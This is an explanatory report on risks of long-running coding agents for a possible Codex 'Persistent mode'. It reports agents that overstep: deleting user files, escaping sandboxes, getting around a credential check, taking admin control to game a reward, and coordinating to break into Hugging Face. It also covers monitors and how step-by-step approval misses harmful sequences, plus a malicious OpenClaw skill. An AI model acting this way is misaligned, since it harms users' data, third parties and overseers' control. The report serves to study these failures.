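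Anthropic's Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion of 48,000 files to a coding agent's handling of junctions, which are links that make one Windows folder appear inside another.

In the virtual machine case, though, Sol had the three names the user had approved, failed to find them and picked other targets. A slip cannot explain this, because the commands worked as intended.

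Kudish's case seems to combine the two explanations, since Sol overstepped by starting a cleanup nobody had asked for, and the faulty path then sent the deletion to the wrong place. Lemos's case looks similar, because he had asked only for test data and the model described running the destructive tests as a mistake. Shumer's is the closest to a pure slip, at least if he had requested the cleanup.

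The two problems need different remedies because checking the target of a deletion can catch a wrong path, but not a model's deliberate choice of the wrong machine.

### Which safeguards would have worked

Vaughan writes that none of the reported deletions happened with Codex's sandbox or approval prompts turned on. The table shows the likely effect of different safeguards, assuming each user had started Codex in a project folder.

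| Case | What would probably have stopped it | What might have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Shumer's files | The sandbox, because most of the files were outside any one project | A reviewer who assumed that `$HOME` was the temporary folder |
| Lemos's database | Keeping the live database's password away from the agent, or the sandbox's network block if the database was on another server | An approval prompt for "run the tests", which looks harmless |
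| Kudish's files | The sandbox, for anything outside the project | An instruction to delete only temporary files, since the path was wrong |
| OpenAI's virtual machines | A login that worked only for the three approved machines | An approval prompt, if the user didn't check the numbers |

The sandbox would have been the most dependable protection for the two home directories. But if a user starts Codex in the home directory, the whole directory becomes the workspace, and the sandbox allows deletions there.

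Sottiaux said that model review rejects high-risk actions of this kind, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026). Model review would have had a good chance of stopping the deletion in the virtual-machine case, because the reviewing model is given the user's messages and could have compared the numbers.

Reading the agent's private reasoning could also help. OpenAI found that Sol described planned deletions more openly there than GPT-5.5 did, which made them easier for a monitor to detect. However, Codex's reviewing model doesn't see that reasoning, and in the `$HOME` cases the reasoning would probably have mentioned only a temporary folder.

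This protection works only if users leave it on. Another user in the *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* thread had enabled full access because the sandboxed agent couldn't create files without running Python scripts, and then lost 240 gigabytes of data.

### What OpenAI changed

In July, Sottiaux promised new instructions for the model, more guidance towards safer permission settings, extra safeguards in the harness and a detailed post-mortem. The new instructions partly reversed the decision to omit written warnings.

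By 20 August, Codex checked the target of a deletion command before running it, according to *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), the consultancy Renascence's summary of reporting by The Decoder. OpenAI had also removed a way that full access could be turned on by accident. Some users may therefore have lacked protection they thought they had, which weakens the argument that they had accepted the risk.

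Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* adds that OpenAI told Codex not to reuse system variables such as `$HOME` for temporary folders, and gave its models further safety training. Codex users didn't get a retrained model immediately; on 6 August, Codex was still running the July version of Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update to the system card.

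These changes deal well with the `$HOME` mistake, but overstepping has been harder to remove. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model went ahead with tasks without asking permission. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays this from The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI had also found Sol's tendency to overstep before release, but released it anyway.

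A user, lasertiger, has since filed an unconfirmed report about GPT-6 Sol, a newer model that OpenAI did release. *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers* puts the cost of the incident at more than $10,000.

### The same mistakes overnight

Shumer's and Kudish's files were on their own systems, so the rule in Persistent mode's template about asking before making outside changes would not have applied. It is less clear whether the rule would have applied to Lemos's database, because he controlled it but it may have run on another company's server.

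With full access, only the template's general sentence about scope would have covered the home folders. The model would have had to identify the deletion as outside the task, and Sol was prone to misjudging what a task included.

The template's preference for closely related follow-ups might not help either, because removing temporary files is a sensible follow-up to a test. Kudish's losses began with a cleanup after the requested work was done.

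Persistent mode could also make overstepping more likely. OpenAI suspected that Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning efforts partly explained the increase in level 3 behavior, and observed that the effects could be stronger when the system prompt emphasised sustained persistence. Persistent mode's template is a system prompt about continuing to work, although it also contains limits. OpenAI has not published tests of how models behave with this template.

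The user's presence helps less when an agent deletes files quickly. At the speed alleged for Claude Code, about 470 files a second, even a user watching the screen could save only part of a folder. In the case of the virtual machines, Sol stopped when the user objected, and it might have continued with the next step if the user had been asleep.

OpenAI advised users to supervise Sol's coding work, particularly on long runs. A user who is asleep can't do that, and a manual backup made before bed won't include anything the agent does afterwards. An overnight agent therefore needs a sandbox that stays on and automatic backups stored where it can't delete them.

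## The long-running OpenAI model that was paused and redeployed

In 2026 OpenAI paused an internal model that often kept looking for ways around its restrictions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July that year, describes what went wrong and how the company redeployed the model. The report is highly relevant to Persistent mode because OpenAI designed this model to work by itself for very long periods.

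The same model had already produced a notable mathematical result. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n* itself. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that the model had disproved this by finding arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The model was a general-purpose reasoning model that OpenAI had not trained specifically for mathematics. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s maths-cracking AI kept escaping its sandbox, so it pulled the plug*, some observers were sure it was GPT-6, but OpenAI had not said whether it was.

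### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI gave the model this task in an internal evaluation. The model found a better way to reduce the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the small model.

OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The contest's instructions ask entrants to open a pull request on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. The sandbox should have blocked this, but after an hour the model found a weakness and used it to open a public pull request.

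The sandbox had seemed secure partly because earlier models gave up on the pull request. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt to get past a barrier has an independent 1% chance of success. The chance of getting past it at least once is about 5% in five attempts and 63% in 100. A model that learns from its failures would probably do better.

OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other entrants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest. Accidentally publishing a faster training method is fairly harmless. Publishing customer data the same way would have been much worse, and closing the pull request wouldn't have made the data private again.

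The model ignored an instruction and also got past a technical barrier that should have held even if it had misread every instruction, which makes the episode more serious than an ordinary misunderstanding. The Next Web reports that the writer Ed Zitron mocked "escaping sandbox" as a dramatic way to say that the model ignored instructions, but his description leaves out the barrier.

An agent in Persistent mode could easily face a similar conflict. Many projects contain instructions to upload finished work or announce it to a team, but the user may have asked the agent to keep it private. The long-running model's instruction was more specific than the template's rule about outside systems, and the model still published its work.

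### When every step looks acceptable

In another case, the model was working on a problem that other systems had already solved, and it tried to retrieve their private solutions. A security check on credentials blocked its first attempt, so the model found a way around the check. It stated both to the user and in its reasoning that it intended to get around the check.

OpenAI concluded that a model running for a long time can learn what an approval system fails to catch. OpenAI's existing controls mostly judged one action at a time, as Codex's approval prompts do, but a series of individually acceptable actions can lead to a result that nobody would have approved.

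As a harmless example, suppose a project has 400 tests that together take 12 minutes to run. The user asks the agent to get the everyday test run below four minutes, but says every test must still run before a release.

| The agent's action | How it looks by itself | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the 40 slowest tests into a separate folder | Tidying | All 400 tests still run |
| Makes the everyday test command skip that folder | A common way to save time | The everyday run takes three minutes, and the slow tests still run before a release |
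| Replaces the release test script with the everyday command | Removing duplicate code | The slow tests never run |
| Deletes the slow tests from the release checklist | Updating a document | The team has no reminder that they exist |

A reviewer who judges each action separately could reasonably approve all four. Someone who compares the whole sequence with the original request would see that the third action breaks the user's condition. The agent may not have intended this, as it might have lost track of the condition by then.

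### The pause and the four changes

OpenAI paused internal access to the model because of incidents like these. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon called the model "well loved" and said the pause hurt the company's internal work. OpenAI then made four changes.

OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into new tests. Its earlier tests had missed these failures, partly because a short test gives a model little time to hit a barrier and keep trying. OpenAI reports that models that did better on the new tests also behaved more safely in real use. The new tests cover only the kinds of failure OpenAI already knows about.

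OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions. It had found that its models became worse at this during long runs, and it reports that the trained model stayed aligned for longer.

The third change was a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops and looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's restriction or a safety limit. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. This went further than the system OpenAI had described in March. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that the March system reviewed coding sessions after they ended and sent suspicious cases to people. A Persistent-mode session might have no planned end, so such a review could come very late or not at all.

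Finally, OpenAI made it easier for users to inspect long sessions, see what the model had done and follow the monitor's interventions.

The monitor can also pause work that is fine. Suppose it checks a session every ten minutes, and each check has a 1% chance of wrongly pausing it. Over eight hours it makes 48 checks, so there is a 38% chance of at least one false alarm. If the user is asleep, the agent might then do nothing until morning. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tried to reduce unnecessary pauses without weakening the protection.

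In September, OpenAI extended this kind of monitoring to all outside use of GPT-6 Astra with tools, through a system that it says parallels the internal one. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra had received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a substantial improvement, although the count excludes anything the monitor missed.

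### The replay test

Before restoring access, OpenAI tested the new monitoring by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. It gave three examples:

- The model started a second copy of Codex with the usual protections off, although it could have done the job with them on.
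- After noticing that a resource had disappeared, it logged in to other machines belonging to its user without a good reason. It also tried to log in to machines belonging to other employees, but failed.
- When its commands kept hanging, it issued one that would have stopped every program it was allowed to stop on that machine. The command timed out before it took effect.

The low rating is easiest to defend in the third case, because the command could have affected only one machine. Even there, the harm was small partly because the command failed. The attempt to reach colleagues' machines is more worrying, because the user alone could not have authorised it. Something other than the monitor stopped it, presumably ordinary access controls.

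OpenAI also couldn't recreate the situations perfectly in the replay, and the model didn't always try the same thing again. All the situations came from past incidents, so the test shows little about how the monitor would handle a new kind of misbehavior.

OpenAI left out most of the figures that outsiders would need to judge the result. It didn't say how many incidents occurred, how many situations it replayed, or what share of the bad actions the old and new systems caught. It also gave no false-alarm rate, no measure of how much the memory training helped, and no dates for the pause. By 20 July the model had been back in limited use for several weeks, and OpenAI had seen no "serious circumvention" of the safeguards. How reassuring that is is hard to tell without knowing how much people used the model in those weeks.

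### Did the model forget, or did it override its instructions?

Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing a candid account, but argued that forgetting could not be the main problem. In his view, the model put its goal ahead of its instructions, and the new safeguards mostly catch its attempts to do so without removing the motivation.

The credential case supports him. The model described the security check and its plan to get around it, so it had plainly not forgotten the check. The NanoGPT case is less clear. The Slack instruction may have had less influence after a long run, or the model may have treated the contest's rules as more important. Either way, an hour of failed attempts had given it evidence that somebody didn't want it to reach GitHub.

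OpenAI mentioned memory training only as an example of its alignment work, so it may have done more to address the motive than it described. But the published replay results cover only what the safeguards caught, so they don't show whether the model now tries less often.

An agent can lose track of its goal, or it can still pursue the goal but lose track of the restrictions on how to reach it. These problems are easy to confuse, so outside experiments that test for them separately are useful here.

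### Do agents lose sight of the goal?

Goal drift is a gradual departure from an assigned objective. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it with a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told a model either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The model then received news stories and messages from employees and investors that pushed it towards the other goal, but none contained an order to switch.

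The drift score compares the share of its budget that the agent invests in line with its goal in two runs, one without pressure and one with it:

drift = share without pressure − share with pressure

If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. A rise counts as zero. When the prompt simply stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 with the profit goal and between 0.25 and 0.37 with the emissions goal. A more forceful prompt, which told the model to ignore the other objective completely, reduced drift in every case.

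In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. The models were generally worse at selling the stocks they no longer needed than at buying the right new ones.

To find the cause, the researchers replaced the temporary phase with filler text of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction didn't explain much of it. When they filled the history with examples of the agent giving meaningless replies, the drift scores rose with the number of examples. The models may therefore have been copying the pattern of their own earlier behavior, though Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive. An agent in Persistent mode that has made many unrequested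 follow-ups might likewise keep making them partly because of that history.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models did much better on the basic test, with almost no drift over 30 steps under pressure in models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But when these models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the original goal, and in the hardest version of the test only GPT-5.1 did. A Codex user who changes models partway through a long session would create a similar handover.

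The best evidence on current models comes from much longer runs. *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build computer games from scratch. A typical run took about 1,000 model calls, and the agents' histories were compacted several times. Another language model judged sampled actions from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, both running in Codex CLI, and from Kimi K3, a Chinese model. It found that 100% of Astra's actions, 99.7% of Sol's and 96.1% of Kimi K3's still served the task.

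In most of its lapses, Kimi broke a rule about how to work, for example by starting to write code when the request was only for a plan. Excluding these lapses, its score rises to 99.3%. Forgetting the goal therefore seems to be a minor problem for the best agents today. This fits OpenAI's experience with its long-running model, which pursued its goal very persistently.

These high percentages can still hide a serious incident. If one of an agent's 1,000 actions got past a sandbox, the other 99.9% could still serve the task, and a reviewer who checked only a sample would probably miss that one action.

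### Restrictions fade sooner

Tests of rule-following are less reassuring. *MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 100 software projects, each with about seven successive requests and 91 rules on matters such as naming, file handling and testing. The table shows the average share of rules that four of the models followed early and late in a project.

| Model | Requests 1–2 | Requests 9–10 |
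|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 85.8% | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.4% | 76.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.6% | 58.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.4% | 49.7% |

The models almost never followed every rule on the late requests. GLM-5.2, the best model overall, did so on 27.6% of the early requests and 2.6% of the late ones. Some of the decline may have come from the work getting harder as the projects grew. The models had particular trouble when a user changed an existing rule, which people often do during a long job.

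Models may be especially likely to break prohibitions as a conversation gets longer. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave models a file of formatting rules near the start of a debugging conversation and added about 10,000 tokens of tool descriptions. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 but only 33% of the time by turn 16, when it still included a required incident number in every response.

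Two other models showed the same pattern, while Gemma 4 31B followed the ban throughout. Repeating the rules restored compliance if it had not already fallen too far. Models may treat a ban on bullet points differently from a ban on changing a database, which is more important. Still, an agent that always formats its reports correctly may have stopped following the database ban.

In these conversations, the text the model read still contained the rules. Compaction can remove them. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested this with rules such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. Seven models each read a rule, did other work and then received a request that would break it. No model broke a rule when the full history was available, but after a single compaction the models broke rules in 30% of cases, ranging from 0% for one model to 59% for two others.

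The models broke the rule in 38% of cases where the summary dropped it and in none where the summary kept it. Repeating the rule after each compaction took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero. Rules specific to one organisation were affected far more than general safety rules, such as not revealing personal data, which models tend to follow without a reminder.

Chen used very short summaries, and violations fell to 7% when the limit was raised to 300 words. Codex's summaries may keep more than that, and Astra can also search its earlier history.

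Compaction caused no extra violations when Chen put the rule in the system prompt, which stayed intact, but it raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user's message. Persistent mode's own instructions are part of the system prompt, so the sentence about not broadening the scope would probably remain during a long overnight run. But the user usually sets that scope in an ordinary message, which compaction could remove.

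A user can reduce this risk by writing lasting restrictions in `AGENTS.md`. Wen and colleagues found that rules in such files held up better over a project than rules in messages. But the model may still break a rule that is in its context.

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested this by putting a rule in `AGENTS.md` and giving coding agents 12 tasks in a row. In one setting, the rule told the agent to save time by skipping a repeated login check, while comments in the code argued that the check was important for security. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first, but by the ninth task it broke the rule in all ten runs. A second model that read the sessions classed these violations as deliberate.

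Many users would welcome the extra security check, and the other two models rarely broke this rule. But GPT-5 mini had the instruction available and acted against it anyway, which is what Mowshowitz suspected OpenAI's long-running model of doing. Better memory alone would not prevent this kind of failure.

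## The part persistence played in the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. Most of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. They were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not connect them with the attack until 20 July.

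The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent that lacks a file leaves a note in a shared store of software packages, asking other agents for it. Such notes grow into a message board. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package store. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board. They let the evaluation continue. |
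| 4–7 July | Heavy agent traffic crashes the store. OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the board, and resumes testing. |
| 8 July | Agents get back online and start a new board. |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face access keys in a public dataset and shares them. |
| 11–13 July | Agents run commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and copy four private code repositories. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in. |
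| 19–21 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to the agents. OpenAI announces its involvement. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model. |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble before the attack.

OpenAI attributes the agents' behavior to reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorized communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. Persistence probably made the other three more likely, since an agent that gives up early has little reason to cheat, ask for help, or join another agent's project.

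### Tasks with no way to finish

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the July message board. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as a given solved one (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700).

Some of these tasks may have been very hard rather than impossible. OpenAI also allowed an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study risks from AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that ExploitGym's creators consider roughly 30–40% of the targets impossible to attack through the specified flaw. That is more than the share no model had solved, perhaps because OpenAI's grader checked only the flag and accepted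 answers that models had reached without using the specified flaw.

The agent that started the July board had one of the impossible tasks. The target program discarded the output of the flaw the agent was supposed to use, so the flaw could never reveal the flag. The agent worked this out, but instead of stopping and reporting the problem, it created a folder in the package store whose name was a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents were posting there.

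OpenAI also found that agents with higher reasoning effort were more likely to use the board. To measure the most the models could do, it had given them a range of token allowances, some far larger than its products offer. Because OpenAI set the allowances, this is better evidence than a comparison of agents that happened to run for different lengths of time. But a larger allowance lets an agent both think harder and work longer, and the published results don't separate the two effects. If working longer is the main cause, Persistent mode would carry some of the same risk even at a low reasoning effort.

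### How training rewarded getting past obstacles

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. Most cases OpenAI sees are fairly mundane, such as finding the answer on a public website or in a project's version history. The research model had learned more elaborate methods during reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes behavior more common when it earns high scores on tasks.

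In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a test copy of a social network and set its "updated" time to noon on 22 April 2025. The interface had no way to set the time. The agent searched its surroundings, found that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take full control of the machine and changed the time. It received a positive reward. Someone who hired a contractor for this job would have wanted to be told that the feature was missing.

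OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the research model. This suggests that training strengthened the behavior and that ExploitGym's broken tasks were not the only cause. OpenAI did not report training a comparable model without such rewards, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The July agents also kept working after they had an answer that OpenAI's grader would have accepted. According to Greenblatt's summary, within four hours they found a universal cheat that let them calculate the flag for any task. But their instructions allowed them to exploit only the specified flaw, and the published ExploitGym paper led them to expect a check on how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI had not included that check, but the agents spent days looking for ways to fool it.

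They persisted partly because they misjudged what would count as finished. Something similar could happen in Persistent mode if the user leaves out a stopping condition and the model has to guess one.

### What METR and Redwood found about the agents' motives

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts. They estimate that 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved and Sol for about 5%. Without the number of agents launched on each model, those shares don't show how much more likely the persistent model was to join.

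The investigators found that information about the grader was usually a stronger motive for the agents than finding solutions online, which is the motive OpenAI describes. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the grader, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping the group. An agent could have several motives, but the grader was the main one for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

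Some agents gave up their own tasks to help the others. They ran experiments that could crash their runs, or submitted their work early so the group could learn how the grader behaved. These agents were not persistent in the ordinary sense, but the group's project continued without them.

The board's founder also passed its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and a much larger allowance. That agent then coordinated hundreds of others. A time limit on each agent would not have ended the project, because the next agent could continue from the notes. Persistent mode's record of unfinished work would let legitimate jobs continue in the same way.

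Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner for access because it considered this social engineering. None alerted a human, and the investigators found only three to six that considered doing so. One of those reasoned that there was no user to notify.

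The attack faded after a large share of the runs ended simultaneously early on 12 July. The investigators could not establish why they ended. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. One of them received an error message, interpreted it as a temporary overload and decided to wait until the service recovered.

The figures on motives are less certain than the rest. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts, and they did not check its classification of motives in detail. Their investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training, so that part of the explanation comes from OpenAI alone.

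### Training models to stop safely

OpenAI still wants persistent models, which it calls crucial for complex tasks. In response to the break-in, it aims to change what they do when a task is broken. It is expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent did a task as well as whether it succeeded. These graders reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

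An example with invented scores shows why rewarding a justified stop could help. Suppose training gives one point for an accepted answer and nothing otherwise. On a broken task, an honest stop scores 0, while a cheat with a 5% chance of fooling the grader has an expected score of 0.05. If a justified stop scores 0.3, stopping is better than that cheat. But a cheat that works half the time still has a higher expected score, 0.5, so the grader also has to detect and penalise cheating.

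Rewarding stops can also make a model give up too easily. An agent with a 20% chance of solving a hard task would have an expected reward of 0.3 for declaring it broken and 0.2 for trying, so it would do better to stop unless the grader can tell hard tasks from impossible ones. ExploitGym gives only an estimate of how many of its tasks are impossible. Codex users already complain that it stops too soon, so OpenAI has a commercial reason to keep the reward for stopping fairly low.

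OpenAI is also building training tasks that teach models to keep to the original job and permissions over long runs, even if they come across exposed passwords or persuasive messages from other agents. Other new tasks teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions.

It is unclear how much of this went into GPT-6 Astra. In August, OpenAI wrote that it was already incorporating many of its alignment advances into its next generation of models, but it didn't specify which ones Astra would get. An incident on 19 July had given reason for concern about that generation. Agents running on another model from Astra's family used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access to the package store, then took control of part of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI says that model had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behavior.

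OpenAI paused Astra's training for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold. Mowshowitz reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". The new training may be part of the reason Astra had a better record than Sol in simulated Codex work, but OpenAI has not separated its effect from that of other differences between the models.

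### Would Codex's safeguards have worked?

OpenAI ran the July evaluations without the safeguards it uses in its products. It argues that those safeguards would have flagged the behavior, and it has since tested two of them that matter to Codex users.

The ordinary Codex harness and system prompt encourage the model to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments on ExploitGym, they could reduce the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI also ran auto-review of approval requests on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

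The reduction from the harness and prompt is large, if it holds up. Such a large reduction means the same model can behave very differently depending on its instructions, so results from the ordinary Codex prompt may not apply to Persistent mode, which would add instructions to look for more work.

Even a rare failure can matter when agents share what they find. In July, a single agent found the first Hugging Face keys and posted them for the other agents. If the failure rate fell a hundredfold, there would still be seven attackers instead of 700. Auto-review helps only if users leave it on.

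OpenAI has also extended the monitoring of its models' reasoning. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI ran this test after it had studied the incident and improved the monitor's ability to detect this kind of behavior.

### Do the fixes treat the cause?

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Mowshowitz counters that large training sets will always contain some broken tasks, that companies make models persistent on purpose, and that security will sometimes fail. A model therefore has to behave well even when the people who train and test it make ordinary mistakes.

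He thinks the underlying problem is that the model tries to cheat at all. Patching each loophole or catching the agent with a monitor doesn't remove that tendency. Training against the cheating that graders detect could even teach a model to cheat only when it expects to get away with it. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Mowshowitz had made a similar argument about the long-running model that OpenAI paused earlier.

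Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* also treats the break-in as a textbook case of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its makers did not intend. That description fits the search for information about the grader better than it fits the agents that sacrificed their own runs, unless those agents had come to treat the group's success as their own.

The objection applies most to the product safeguards, which mostly restrain or catch a model already inclined to overstep. It applies less to the training for safe stopping, because that changes which behavior is rewarded. Mowshowitz himself welcomes much of the training plan as practical improvements, but doubts the approach will keep working as models become more capable. OpenAI has not yet published results that would settle this, such as how often a model trained this way still looks for a way around a broken task when no monitor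 is running.

### What carries over to a Codex user's machine

| In the July tests | For someone using Codex |
|---|---|
| Most agents ran on a research model trained for persistence. | Users get other models. But Sol, which OpenAI released that month, also took part. |
| OpenAI had left out the product safeguards. | They are available, but users can turn some of them off. |
| Tens of thousands of agents ran at once and shared a package store. | A user normally runs one agent or a few. Subagents and queued messages still let them influence each other. |
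| The assignment was to attack software. | Ordinary programming gives the agent less reason to look for security flaws. |
| Many tasks were impossible. | This carries over, because real projects have dead links, missing files and faulty tests. |
| Some agents could work for days. | Persistent mode would make such runs easier to start. |
| Agents saw no user to notify. | Persistent mode would include a tool for messaging the user. |

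The whole attack is unlikely to be repeated from one person's laptop, because it depended on hundreds of agents sharing their discoveries, but the early stages needed much less. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. It had no internet access, so it tried to trick the package store into fetching the files. The attempt failed, but the agent had been assigned ordinary office work that involved no hacking.

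Bad instructions can also spread between just two agents. In July, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead. A Codex session that accepts queued messages therefore needs a reliable way to tell which ones come from the user.

Suppose Codex is working overnight on a failing test that needs a file from a password-protected server, and the user forgot to provide the password. Codex could stop safely by telling the user what is missing, then doing other permitted work or sleeping. A more persistent agent might search the computer for a saved password, as Sol did in the data-processing case, which would not require discovering a new security flaw. Persistent mode's template requires permission to change outside systems, but that rule may not cover looking for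 a password or using it to read a file.

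## OpenClaw and the persistent agents OpenAI runs internally

Well before WIRED found the Persistent-mode code, people were running agents that wake up by themselves and message their users. The best known is OpenClaw, a free, open-source assistant that runs around the clock, often on a computer its user owns. The developer Peter Steinberger released it in late 2025, and it soon had more than 100,000 stars (roughly like bookmarks) on GitHub, according to the security company HiddenLayer.

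Users write to OpenClaw through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* explains that OpenClaw can browse the web, shop, edit files, send email and control desktop programs, and that it remembers conversations from months earlier. One developer had an OpenClaw agent build Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the site had more than 1.5 million registered agents in less than a week.

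### One wake-up

A background program called the Gateway keeps OpenClaw connected to the messaging apps. It "runs until stopped", according to OpenClaw's *Gateway (daemon) runbook* (2025), and a supervising program restarts it after a crash. The agent's instructions and memories are in ordinary text files, such as `AGENTS.md` and `MEMORY.md`, so the user can open them and correct mistakes.

The Gateway wakes the model at regular intervals, and OpenClaw calls each wake-up a heartbeat. The default interval was 30 minutes in January 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026). The user can list what the model should check in `HEARTBEAT.md`. A community template, *HEARTBEAT.md Example*, has the agent check the inbox every half hour, background tasks every hour and the calendar every two hours.

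1. At 9:30 the timer starts a new turn, although the user has written nothing.
2. OpenClaw works out which checks are due. This time it is only the inbox.
3. It sends the model a prompt in the position where a user's message would normally go. OpenClaw's default text includes "Consider outstanding tasks" and a reminder to check on the user now and then during the day.
4. The model looks through the inbox for urgent messages from approved senders.
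5. If it finds none, it replies with a fixed code that means nothing needs attention. OpenClaw removes the code and discards the reply if no more than 30 characters remain, so the user hears nothing. If an accountant needs a signature by noon, the model writes a message, and by default it goes to the chat the user last used.
6. OpenClaw waits until 10:00 and starts again.

The third step carries some risk because text in the user's position normally has the user's authority. The model must not treat text from a timer as permission for anything.

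Persistent mode would check much more often during active work, at times the model chooses. OpenClaw mostly follows a fixed timer, although its agent can schedule its own check-ins, according to the personal notes *Heartbeat and Cron*. OpenClaw's slower pace saves money. At the illustrative prices used earlier, 48 wake-ups a day with a history of 100,000 tokens would cost about $5 if the servers kept the history cached and about $27 if they didn't.

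### Skills and hidden instructions

Users extend OpenClaw with skills, which can contain programs as well as instructions. Codex uses skills with the same basic structure. A sponsored article on Cybersecurity Dive describes a normal-looking OpenClaw skill that delivered malware designed to steal saved passwords, login sessions and the keys developers use to reach cloud services.

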